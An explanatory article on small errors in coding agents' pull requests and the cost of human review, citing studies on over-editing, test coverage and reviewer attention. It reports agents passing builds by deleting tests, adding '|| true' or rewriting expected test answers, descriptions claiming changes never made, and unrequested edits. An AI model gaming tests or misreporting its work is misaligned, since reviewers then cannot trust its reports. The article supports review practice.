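# Small errors in AI-written code changes and the work of reviewing them

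## How agents change code and how people check it

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase (a program's source files), edits files, runs commands and tests, and submits a change, with little step-by-step human direction. Someone is supposed to review the change before it joins the project's shared code. Agents' changes often look right and pass their tests but contain a small mistake or an unrequested edit, which the reviewer has to find.

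With older AI tools, programmers at least glance at the code as they add it to a file. Autocomplete proposes the next few characters or lines as the programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores each proposal. A chat assistant answers a question with code, which the programmer then puts into a file. An agent edits files itself, often several of them, and the reviewer may be the first person to see the result.

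Studies differ in whether they separate coding assistants from agents. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, treat the two as separate technologies, with separate adoption dates at 718 firms, and their finding that code review holds up output is for agents. *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, a Stack Overflow article from CodeRabbit, which sells a machine reviewer, compares human work with "AI co-authored" changes. CodeRabbit identified these changes from traces such as commit messages, so the label could cover anything from a few accepted completions to a change that an agent wrote alone. A rate for "AI code" in one study therefore may not apply to agents in another.

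Agents' share of coding work has grown fast. It is usually measured in pull requests, which are proposed sets of edits, or patches, submitted for others to review before they join the shared code. More than 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to Rojas's *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (2026). Its numbers come from *Octoverse* (2026), the yearly statistics of GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform. The true share is probably higher, because the count includes only agents that GitHub could detect. The count also covers pull requests rather than lines of code, and it doesn't measure software quality, as EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) points out. Figures for code itself come from individual companies. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated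 75% of its new code, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

### One small request, from instruction to merge

Suppose a shop's monthly report leaves out every invoice dated on the last day of the month. A developer tells an agent to make the function `invoices_in_period` include the end date.

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, replayed 7,660 successful agent sessions edit by edit and sorted the steps into six roles: exploring, reproducing the fault, probing, fixing, refining and cleaning up. On the invoice request, exploring means searching the codebase for the function's name and opening the file. The agent might then write a throwaway script that asks for March's invoices and shows that the 31st is missing. It edits the comparison, runs the project's tests, and deletes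 the script. What remains is the patch, which a reviewer sees as a diff, the line-by-line record of what the change adds and removes:

```diff
 def invoices_in_period(invoices, start, end):
-    """Return invoices from start up to, but not including, end."""
+    """Return invoices from start to end, both included."""
     return [inv for inv in invoices
-            if start <= inv.date < end]
+            if start <= inv.date <= end]
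```

The patch removes the lines marked with a minus sign and adds those marked with a plus sign. The other lines give context. The fix adds one character, changing `<` to `<=`. The agent also rightly updated the docstring, the comment in triple quotes that tells other programmers what the function does.

The agent then writes a title and description and opens a pull request. This starts the automatic checks, called continuous integration (CI), in which a clean machine builds the program, runs the tests and any other tools the team has chosen, and shows a pass or a failure. A person then reads the diff and comments. GitHub says that when a developer mentions its own agent, Copilot, in a comment, Copilot adds its revision to the same pull request, and someone else must approve before the patch is merged into the shared code.

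The pull request usually doesn't include the reasoning behind the change. A human author can explain why the end date belongs in the range and which alternatives looked worse. Agents reason too, but Osmani (2026) notes in *Agentic Code Review* that their reasoning is mostly lost once the diff exists, so the reviewer has to infer the intent from the code and the description.

### What each check can detect

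A compiler translates source code into something a machine can run, and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. For example, it rejects an unclosed bracket and, in many languages, text where the code needs a number. Python, the language of the example, checks less before the code runs. Syntax errors are a small part of the problem in any case. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) gives only one example in its discussion of syntax bugs, an unclosed bracket.

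Tests run the code. Each one calls a function with a chosen input and compares the result with the answer that the test's author expects:

```python
def test_last_day_included():
    march = invoices_in_period(ALL, date(2026, 3, 1), date(2026, 3, 31))
    assert date(2026, 3, 31) in [inv.date for inv in march]
```

This test fails on the old code and passes on the new, so it is good evidence for the fix, but it doesn't show how the code behaves on the first day of the month.

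Who wrote a test and when also matters, because a test that an agent writes after the fix, and runs only against the fixed code, may simply record whatever the code now does. In the sessions that Goel and colleagues took from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, 81.5% of the agents' patches edited a test file. Of the test-editing patches whose history they could trace, only 8.7% had a test that failed before the fix and passed after it. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* tells reviewers to demand a test that fails on the old behaviour. It also warns that some agents get a failing build to pass by removing tests, or by adding `|| true` to the test command, which makes the command succeed whatever the test results. Osmani describes a less obvious version, in which the agent breaks some behaviour and then rewrites the test's expected answer to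 match, and advises reading changes to tests more carefully than changes to code.

Static analysis checks code, without running it, for known problems such as unused imports, unread variables and unreachable branches. Pylint does this for Python and PMD for Java. These tools work from general rules, and `<` and `<=` are both valid comparisons, so neither triggers a warning.

The remaining check is a human reader, who can compare the change with what the shop needs. Suppose the billing system stores a time of day with each invoice, and `end` stands for midnight at the start of the 31st. Then the one-character fix includes an invoice stamped exactly midnight but still leaves out every invoice issued later that day. The diff doesn't show this, and the test passes because its sample invoices have no times. Somebody who knows the billing system could spot the problem in seconds.

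Reviewers, however, are short of time. GitHub's guide sets out a ten-minute routine for reviewing an agent's pull request: look over the list of files, check for changes to CI, search for duplicates of any new helper function, trace one critical path from input to output, then check security and ask for evidence. Tracing that one path takes three of the ten minutes, and a reviewer who follows the routine exactly could easily miss a wrong boundary elsewhere in the diff.

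### The size of an error and the harm it does

A minor error, as the term is used here, is a mistake that a few changed lines would repair. The definition deliberately leaves out how much damage the mistake does if everyone misses it, because the two have little to do with each other. Take a program that asks a server for data and gives up after five failed attempts:

```python
while attempts < 5:
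    if fetch():
        break
    attempts -= 1    # should be += 1
```

If a retry counter has a minus where the plus should be, it counts down and never reaches its limit of five, so the program keeps retrying for as long as the server keeps failing. Thousands of copies doing this can keep a struggling server down. Fixing the bug means changing one character, as does fixing a misspelled word in a log message, though the misspelling could stay for years and hardly anyone would be worse off.

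A missing permission check also takes only a small change to fix, but it can do great damage. In an article for Stack Overflow, CodeRabbit links logic errors in general to serious outages, but concedes that it cannot tie individual outages in 2025 to AI. The size of a diff is therefore a poor guide to how closely a reviewer needs to read it.

### Six kinds of minor error

The invoice request can go wrong in several small ways, and different checks catch them. The most familiar is a wrong boundary or constant:

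```diff
-            if start <= inv.date < end]
+            if start < inv.date <= end]
```

The range now includes the last day but omits the first, and the test above still passes. Errors like this long predate AI. *Active-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for faults without a bug report, classifies boundary and off-by-one errors as faulty computation. Tests are the right way to catch them, provided that someone has written one for each end of the range. GitHub's guide lists off-by-one errors among the mistakes that can remain in code that compiles and passes every test.

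Sometimes the edit is correct and a second place needed it as well. The report may take its list of invoices from the function and its total from a database query in another file:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM invoices
WHERE date >= :start AND date < :end
```

Now the list includes the 31st and the total does not. This fault is hard to find by reading the diff because it is in a file that the patch never touched. *Active-SWE* catalogues similar faults, such as a missing entry in a registry and a setting that one part of the program fails to pass to another. A compiler catches some of these cases. If a function gains a required input, for example, many compilers will flag every call that lacks it. But they don't give this help for a query written in the code as plain text, and a test would have to compare the list with the total to catch the mismatch.

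An unrequested change may look like an improvement:

```diff
+    if start > end:
+        raise ValueError("start is after end")
```

Before this edit, a reversed range returned an empty list. Now it raises an error, and any page that relied on the empty list will crash. Users complain about such changes often enough that *The Verification Horizon* (2026) gives them a separate label, "overaction", in its classification of complaints about coding assistants. A typical remark is "I didn't ask you to change that." Goel and colleagues give the example of a function that should return nothing when it receives an empty date. The agent makes that fix, but also adds a type check, renames a variable and leaves in a line of logging. The task's tests still pass if any one of these three extras is removed. Changing more than the fix needs is called over-editing, whether or not the extra code works.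 Existing tests catch an unrequested change only when it breaks something they already cover.

Leftovers are scraps of the agent's own working, such as a debugging line, a scratch file or an import that nothing uses:

```diff
+import pdb
+print("DEBUG", start, end, len(invoices))
```

Tests normally pass with these leftovers in place, but static analysis will report unused imports and a reader will quickly notice the rest. Leftovers also seem to be getting rare, at least in successful work. Goel and colleagues found 3,987 blocks of unneeded code in patches for SWE-bench Verified, and only 154 of them came from exploring, reproducing or probing. Counts tend to be higher in studies where a model wrote code in one go and couldn't run it or tidy up as an agent can. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), for instance, Pylint flagged unused function arguments about 33,000 times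 in ChatGPT's Python code and 213,000 times in that of the Chinese model Qwen. Unused imports are a minor problem even in code written this way. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examined 100 files and found 228 import errors, of which 4.8% were unused imports.

A breach of local convention is code that works and is still wrong for this project:

```diff
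+def date_in_range(d, start, end):
+    return start <= d <= end
```

If the project already has a shared function `within_dates` that does the same job, it now has two, and the next person to change the rule may change only one. GitHub's guide adds that agents copy patterns they find, so one duplicate tends to lead to more. Constantin (2026), in *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code*, reports the vendor DesignVerse's figure that unmanaged agents working on legacy systems used a firm's own code less than 60% of the time. DesignVerse has a commercial interest in that number. Static analysis can enforce a convention that someone has written down as a rule, such as the format of names, but checking unwritten conventions takes a reader who knows the project.

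Finally, the code can be right and the words around it wrong:

```python
    """Return invoices from start up to, but not including, end."""
    return [inv for inv in invoices if start <= inv.date <= end]
```

Here the agent fixed the comparison but left the old docstring unchanged. The next programmer who trusts it will add a day to the end date and bill some customers twice. A pull request's description can also mislead, for example by mentioning a new test that is not in the diff. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 agent pull requests and found a serious mismatch between description and code in 1.7%. They classified 432 faulty descriptions by hand, and the most common fault, at 45.4%, was that the description claimed a change the agent had not made. On 600 pull requests that people had labelled,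 their score caught 55% of the misleading descriptions, and about a quarter of the descriptions it flagged were not misleading.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) is more reassuring, finding that agents' descriptions match their diffs in meaning about as closely as human ones do. But it measures this with language models that score how similar two texts are, and a description can be about the right function and still contain a false statement. Compilers and ordinary tests don't check descriptions against the code. Gong and colleagues tried a similarity model of that general type as a detector, and it did far worse than their own rough score.

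### How many small bugs the tests stop

Goel and colleagues directly measured how well tests catch mistakes in what code does. They used mutation testing, which means planting small artificial bugs in working code and counting how many make a test fail. They planted 1,962 bugs in code that agents had patched, across 271 tasks. Existing tests in the files concerned caught 45.6% of the bugs, and tests that the agents had added caught 68.1%. Even the benchmark's own tests, which accompany the known correct fix, caught only 77.1%.

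The agents' tests caught 73.2% of the planted bugs in code that the task required, but 31.2% of those in unneeded code. The benchmark's tests also caught 31.2% in unneeded code, but that figure is partly circular, because the researchers called code unneeded when those same tests still passed without it. The agents' tests had no part in that definition, so their low rate is more informative. It suggests that tests are less likely to cover edits the task didn't require.

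The planted bugs are only a stand-in for the mistakes agents really make, and all of them were in Python. They were also all in code that the patch changed, so the catch rates do not apply to a database query the agent never opened or a docstring that has gone out of date.

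## Why a small error can cost more to find than to fix

When the tests miss a mistake, a person has to find it by reading, which takes much longer than changing a character. The argument that small errors take a lot of work to find starts with the claim that agents write code faster than people read it. A mistake in fluent code also looks like the correct code around it, and automatic checks let some mistakes through, so somebody has to read the whole change to find the few wrong lines. Each step of this argument faces a serious objection, and how much the conclusion matters depends on how often agents err and how much harm a missed error does.

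### Writing speed and reading speed

Osmani says code review used to keep up with programming partly by luck, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. An agent can now write a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph.

A common figure for human reading speed in code review is at most 400 to 500 lines an hour, for no more than 60 to 90 minutes. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends this limit based on 2,500 reviews at Cisco Systems, where 50 developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product for ten months. Smart Bear, which sold Cisco the review tool, did the analysis, and the article omits the underlying statistics. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, point to a slower pace. They analysed sets of 371 and 246 programs from a scheme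 in which programmers review their own work, and found that code reviews at 200 lines an hour or less caught more than half of the defects.

Checking is often easier than writing, though. A finished sudoku takes a minute to check and perhaps half an hour to solve. The same is probably true of code, since few people can write code as fast as they can read it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives an invented example from office work in which a one-page brief takes an analyst 90 minutes by hand, but only 34 if an AI drafts it and the analyst checks it against the sources and corrects two wrong figures. An agent plus a careful reviewer can therefore still save time. But most of the remaining time is spent finding the errors, and code is harder to check than a sudoku, whose rules fit in a sentence. In the invoice example, nobody could tell that the fix was incomplete without knowing that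 the billing system stores a time of day.

### Mistakes that look right

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested how well people recognise a plausible mistake. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. The researchers showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, and asked whether the assertion was right. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. They were equally confident in both cases, at roughly 4 out of 5.

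The mistakes were small. In one example from Kaufman and Murali, a function reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. Its assertion compares every pair of numbers and uses `i != j` to avoid comparing a number with itself. But `i` and `j` are the values, not their positions in the list, so the assertion also skips pairs of separate entries with equal values, and would raise an error on a correct answer for the list 2, 2.

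Explanations in plain English didn't help overall. Poor ones lowered accuracy compared with good explanations, and raised confidence compared with no explanation. In a follow-up with ten developers who talked through their reasoning, many compared the assertion with the documentation clause by clause, a method that can easily miss an error in the logic. The assertions came from two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but that doesn't make the remaining mistakes easier to spot.

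People miss small errors in ordinary code too. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, asked 106 participants, most of them software developers, to review five short Java files of at most 63 lines each, without telling them that two of the files contained a bug. In one, according to the comment, customers at levels 2 to 4 got a 10% discount, but the code gave it only to those above level 2. In the other, a missing `break` statement doubled the shipping cost for orders to the UK. About half of the reviewers missed each bug, and 30 of the 106 found neither. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites a study of real projects in which 54% to 56% of reviews missed bugs.

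So the argument applies to human code as well, and hidden errors are not new. But agents increase the volume, and their code often lacks a check that human code has usually had before review, a reading by its author. The Cisco data suggest how much that reading helps. In about 15% of the reviews, the authors had gone through their own change and annotated it for the reviewer, and the reviewers then found hardly any defects. Smart Bear looked through 300 of these reviews and concluded that the authors had mostly caught their own mistakes while preparing, rather than that the notes had made the reviewers less careful.

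### What good tests change

Even a team with good tests has reason to read the code, because reviews, analysis tools and tests catch different classes of defects, as Boehm and Basili (2001) report in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*. *Seven Truths About Peer Reviews* gives an older rule of thumb, that a single stage of testing is unlikely to remove more than 35% of defects, while inspections typically find 50% to 70%. Tests can do better than that, and the agents' own tests in Goel and colleagues' study caught 68% of the planted bugs. But tests also need checking. If an agent writes them, somebody has to decide whether they check for the right behaviour, which is close to the task that Kaufman and Murali's programmers did so badly.

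Good tests do weaken the case for reading the code in another way, because they leave the reader fewer mistakes to find, and the reading takes just as long.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent makes an average of one error per 500 lines and a reviewer reads 400 lines an hour. If errors occur independently, a 500-line change has about a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of containing no errors and about a 63% chance of containing at least one. Reading the change takes 75 minutes, while repairing an error takes one minute.

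Now suppose a better agent makes a tenth as many errors. The chance of at least one error in a change falls to 1 − e⁻⁰·¹, or about 10%, but the reviewer still needs 75 minutes to read the 500 lines. Since there is on average one error in every ten changes, the reading time per error present rises from 75 minutes to 750, or twelve and a half hours. The team is still better off, because it has fewer errors for the same amount of reading.

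*PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the work of reviewing a repair grows with the size of the edit, not the size of the bug. This reviewer would save more than half an hour if half as many lines had changed, but no time if the error rate were halved.

### When reading pays

Reading pays when the harm it prevents is greater than the time it takes:

**error rate × lines × chance of catching an error × cost of an escaped error > cost of reading**

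The error rate is per line, and both costs are in minutes of work. Boehm and Basili put the median chance of catching an error at about 60%, from studies that range from 31% to 93%. With one error per 500 lines, the left-hand side is 0.6 (1/500 × 500 × 0.6) times the cost of an escaped error. That exceeds 75 minutes when an escaped error costs more than 125 minutes. With a tenth as many errors, an escaped error would have to cost more than 1,250 minutes, or nearly 21 hours.

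The number of lines turns out not to matter, because it multiplies both sides: a change twice as long has twice as many errors and takes twice as long to read. That holds only while the reviewer stays equally alert, and the Cisco reviewers found fewer defects per line once a change passed 200 lines. Reading speed and catch rate matter a good deal, as these break-even costs show:

| Reading speed and catch rate | One error per 500 lines | One error per 5,000 lines |
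|---|---|---|
| 400 lines an hour, 60% | 125 minutes | 1,250 minutes |
| 400 lines an hour, 93% | 81 minutes | 806 minutes |
| 400 lines an hour, 31% | 242 minutes | 2,419 minutes |
| 200 lines an hour, 60% | 250 minutes | 2,500 minutes |

Kemerer and Paulk's result makes the top row look generous, since their reviewers caught just over half of the defects at half that speed.

The hardest number to supply for the rule is the average time lost to an escaped error, taken over all the errors that might escape. A misspelt log message will never take up two hours of anyone's time, but a retry counter that keeps a struggling server down easily could, and a few very bad errors can dominate the average. Boehm and Basili cite an analysis of nine large IBM products in which about 0.3% of the defects accounted for about 90% of the downtime. If 99 out of 100 escaped errors do no harm and the other one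 takes 210 hours to fix, the average is 126 minutes, and reading is just about worthwhile. A team that hasn't yet had a 210-hour error will think that reading is a waste of time.

Someone other than the reviewer may also have to deal with a missed error. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming a diff as a decision that weighs effort against benefit, and as rational when the consequences feel remote. It recounts experiments in which people checked more carefully when checking took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious to them.

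A reviewer also doesn't have to read every line with equal care. Boehm and Basili report that about 80% of defects come from 20% of a system's modules. Suppose the same were true within the 500-line change, and the reviewer knew which 100 lines were the risky ones. Reading those would take 15 minutes and cover 0.8 errors on average, so it would save time overall if an escaped error took more than 31 minutes to deal with later. Reading the other 400 lines would take an hour and save time only if an escaped error took more than 500 minutes. This is the best reply to the claim that somebody has to read everything, but it depends on knowing where the risky lines are. Boehm and Basili's figure also describes whole systems that people wrote, not single changes by agents.

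Lijo works out what happens if the reviewer chooses how long to look instead of reading everything once at a fixed speed. Suppose that a defect, if there is one, takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if it escapes. The first minute of checking then has about a one-in-five chance of finding a defect that is there, and finding it saves 590 minutes. That minute is worthwhile only if the chance of a defect is above 5/590, or about 0.85%. Such a reviewer keeps checking until the chance that a defect remains has fallen to 0.85%. Among changes that pass without a defect being found, about 0.85% are therefore defective, whether the AI's error rate was 5% or 30%. A better AI shortens the checking but doesn't make these changes more reliable, until its error rate falls below 0.85% and checking is no longer worthwhile.

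In this model, a tenfold improvement saves about 11.5 minutes of checking. Real reviewers probably fall between the two models, since they speed up when they expect few errors but still have to read the diff. To stop checking altogether, they would need good evidence that the error rate is below the threshold. Lijo calculates that being 95% confident of this takes 352 consecutive drafts that someone has checked and found error-free.

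Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that mandatory human review is no longer worth the effort for routine changes. On this view, people can't see subtle errors in agents' code by reading a diff, so they approve whatever looks right and passes the tests, and the review queue still grows. Monperrus would have other agents review routine changes, and have people review only high-risk changes, new designs and code that the law requires a named person to answer for.

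Much of this fits the break-even rule, under which people should also skip reading where errors are rare and do little harm. But Monperrus offers no new measurements, and "no genuine assurance" is too strong. The reviewers in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment found about half of the bugs even though they had no warning. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* also cites a finding that unreviewed changes were more than twice as likely to introduce bugs as reviewed ones, although this may be because careful teams review more.

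### Rare errors and wandering attention

The break-even figures assume that a reader catches 60% of errors however rare they are, but research on visual search gives reason to doubt that. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people looked for a target that appeared in either 50% or 1% of the displays. They missed 7% of the targets when targets were common and 30% when they were rare, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

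*The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) found that as items become rarer, detection falls with the logarithm of their frequency. The data came from a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

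A recent experiment suggests that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). Sixty people each searched 1,420 displays for a coloured T among Ls. The T appeared in half the displays for one group and in 10% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or about something else. People missed the T more often when it was rare, and mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in most of the analyses.

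*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect even in trained radiologists and airport screeners. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs and making them slow down, but only one raised detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That remedy mixed in bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

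None of these experiments used code. Someone looking for a T knows what a T looks like and answers within seconds, whereas a reviewer doesn't know what form the error will take and has to understand the code to recognise it. A reviewer also finds other things to comment on. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which only about 15% of the changes that came out of reviews concerned what the code does, and most of the others concerned structure and documentation. Finding these other issues might keep a reviewer alert, or it might use up attention on trivia.

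The closest evidence from code itself is about attention fading during a single review. Fregnan and colleagues varied the order of the files. 34 of 56 reviewers found the discount bug when its file came first, and 18 of 50 found it when the file came last. For the missing `break`, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The last file was on screen for 6.1 minutes on average, compared with 8.6 for the first. Most reviewers said they didn't think the file order had affected them.

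If rarity does affect code review, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as better agents make fewer of them. In the worked example, the share of changes with an error fell from 63% to 10%, which is also how often Dewis and colleagues' rare target appeared. Suppose the catch rate dropped in the same proportion as in Wolfe's experiment, from 60% to about 45%. The break-even point would then be about 1,670 minutes instead of 1,250. The size of this effect is a guess, but its direction is plausible.

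### Trusting a tool that is usually right

Psychologists have studied over-trust in machines for decades, mainly in aviation and medicine. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews two forms of it. Complacency means monitoring an automatic system too loosely, and it appears when several tasks compete for people's attention. Automation bias means making errors because of an imperfect aid, either by missing what it failed to flag or by acting on its bad advice. The review found both problems in experts and beginners. Practice alone didn't overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

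*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment with software that warns about dangerous prescriptions. Correct warnings cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, but when the software failed to warn of an error, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people working without it. Passing tests could similarly lead a code reviewer to take the absence of a warning as evidence that the code is correct.

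Bad advice can do even more damage. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers made up the suggestions, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so the figures don't apply to a real product. An agent's confident description of its own patch is a similar suggestion, though the reviewer can compare it with the diff.

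*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research finding that complacency is also more likely when a system is highly reliable. Some of this is sensible, because people should check a reliable system less, but they check too little when they think it is more reliable than it is. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall, once somebody has dealt with the extra errors. A reviewer who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses only about 7 minutes. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions, and Lijo's one experimental test of over-trust used an AI as the reviewer, not a person.

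Direct evidence from programmers doesn't show that they simply trust AI-written code too much. Khojah and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated, varying the labels so that each passage had one for some participants and not for others. The label made people look for longer, by up to 60% on more complex code. But the length of their eye movements, a rough measure of how closely someone reads, hardly changed. The researchers had planted faults in the files but didn't measure how many participants found them, so it isn't clear whether looking longer helped.

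People who know a researcher is recording their eyes may also work more carefully than people with twenty pull requests waiting. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about reviewing AI suggestions apply to agents that act on their own. The psychology is a good reason to expect people to trust agents' code too much, but the percentages from medicine don't describe code review.

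### Errors unlike a colleague's

A reviewer who has worked with someone for years knows which mistakes that person tends to make, such as mishandling time zones, and checks for them. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) found that reviewers of Chromium OS, a Google operating system, were more likely to identify a security defect when they and the author had often reviewed each other's code. The study suggests that such pairs learn each other's style and weak points. But people who often review each other also tend to work on the same parts of a system, so knowing the code may matter as much as knowing the person.

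Agents may also make mistakes where a reviewer wouldn't think to look, perhaps by breaking code that was already correct. Zhan and colleagues gave AI models 1,512 correct programs and asked the models to fix them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol left 48% of the programs unchanged, and 9.3% of the programs it returned failed their tests. A reviewer who expects a repair to go wrong near the bug could miss damage to a line that used to work. But the instruction to fix the programs implied that something was wrong with them, and the study had no human comparison group, so it is unclear whether people would have done the same.

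The fluency of AI-written code may also make its errors harder to find. A beginner who misunderstands a problem often writes awkward code, and reviewers can take the awkwardness as a warning, but an agent can write a wrong condition as neatly as a right one. Kaufman and Murali's results fit this idea but don't prove it, because all of their assertions came from AI, with none from humans for comparison. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the same worry about fluent AI text in medicine, and notes that none of the studies it found had tested it directly. A proper test would give the same reviewers equally small errors from agents and from colleagues, without labelling the source, and compare how many of each they catch.

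Reviewers' unfamiliarity with an agent could also wear off. Many teams use the same few agents, and someone who has read hundreds of changes from one may know its habits as well as a colleague's, at least until a new model replaces it.

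## How much agents change beyond the fix

Every line that the fix didn't need adds to the reviewer's reading time. Counting those lines requires knowing how small the fix could have been. In real projects nobody knows this exactly, because the developer's own patch is one of many possible solutions and may also contain unnecessary changes. Researchers get around this by planting a bug in working code and asking a model to repair it. The smallest repair is then to undo the planted change.

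*Can It Edit?* (2023), a benchmark in which models follow editing instructions, already had a measure, ExcessCode, for unused code in otherwise correct edits. The recent studies go further by comparing each repair with one known to be the smallest.

### Planted bugs

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) of the National University of Singapore built 400 repair tasks for *When Models Edit Too Much* from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python problems with reference solutions and tests. They made one or two small changes to each solution, such as turning `<` into `<=`, shifting a list index by one or swapping `max` for `min`, and kept a task only if the altered code failed its tests. The functions average about ten executable lines and never exceed 34. Half of the repairs change a single token, meaning one name, number, operator or bracket, and none changes more than two lines.

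One of the bugs was an off-by-one error on a single line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60 to validate the input, convert data types, mask missing values and resample a curve. Its version and the one-line repair pass the same five tests. The researchers gave the same function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, each model's median patch ranged from 2 to 60 inserted lines.

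GPT-5.4's patch works but has poor edit fidelity, which is how closely a working fix keeps to the original code and the smallest sufficient change. Zhu and colleagues measure this with the excess edit distance:

**excess distance = d(model output, buggy code) − d(reference patch, buggy code)**

Here d is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one version into the other, divided by the token count of the longer version. It ignores comments and formatting. If a buggy function has 50 tokens and the reference patch changes two, the patch's distance from the buggy function is 2/50, or 0.04. If a model returns a 120-token function that is 85 token edits away from the buggy one, its distance is 85/120, or 0.71. The excess is 0.71 − 0.04, or 0.67. An excess of zero means the model changed about as much as the reference patch did, though not necessarily the same tokens.

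To test whether the measure matches reviewers' judgment, three developers with five to ten years' experience compared 100 pairs of working repairs without seeing the scores or the models' names. Excluding ties, they found the patch with the smaller excess easier to review in 94.8% of pairs and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. A second measure, which counts added branches and nesting, matched their judgments of ease of review only 72.7% of the time. The developers compared patches but didn't look for errors in them, so the test doesn't show how much a smaller patch reduces review time.

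### Large differences between models

The table shows nine of the 50 model settings that Zhu and colleagues tested. In all nine, the model reasons before it answers. For the last two columns, the researchers also asked the model to keep as much of the original code as possible.

| Model | Tasks passed | Excess distance | Passed, asked to preserve | Excess, asked to preserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
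| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.2% | 0.06 | 92.0% | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.07 | 93.0% | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 0.10 | 87.8% | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% | 0.14 | 87.7% | 0.08 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 85.0% | 0.15 | 89.0% | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.27 | 77.0% | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.30 | 83.3% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.39 | 81.0% | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.44 | 78.5% | 0.23 |

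The two Claude models made the smallest edits and also passed the most tasks, so a working repair does not require a large edit. Newer models do not always edit less. OpenAI's models made steadily smaller edits from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, but Claude Opus 4.7 made slightly larger edits than Opus 4.6.

Individual repairs vary widely around these averages. On a larger set made from the same problems, five leading models produced 8,195 working repairs. About a third changed no more than the reference patch. Half exceeded it by more than 0.1 (roughly ten tokens in a function of typical length), and 6.5% exceeded it by 0.5 or more. Working repairs therefore often include a few needless changes, but rarely a rewrite as large as GPT-5.4's 60 lines.

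### What sets off a rewrite, and what it adds

Bugs in slices, which take part of a list, led to the largest edits, with an average excess of 0.35. Wrong list indexes (0.24) and reversed sort orders (0.24) came next, followed by wrong comparisons, inverted conditions and faulty checks for special cases, all at about 0.21. Slice bugs are rare, with only three in the main set of 400 tasks, so their ranking may be based on very few functions.

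Models repaired 87% of the slice bugs, a higher share than for any other kind of bug in this list, so difficulty doesn't explain the pattern. Zhu and colleagues think the cause is ambiguity. A wrong index can suggest that the function lacks a safety check, and the model then adds the check as well as correcting the index.

They also had GPT-5.5 sort the 530 largest rewrites by what the extra code did, and one rewrite could fall into several groups. Of these rewrites, 64% added broad validation or fallbacks, 63% solved the task from scratch instead of patching the existing solution, 35% changed the function's return value or side effects, and 24% added features such as plots or reports. In one case, the original function wrote a separate line of JSON for each processor-use measurement, while GPT-5.5's repair wrote all the measurements as a single list. The tests passed, but a program that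 reads the file line by line would break.

### Extra edits as improvements

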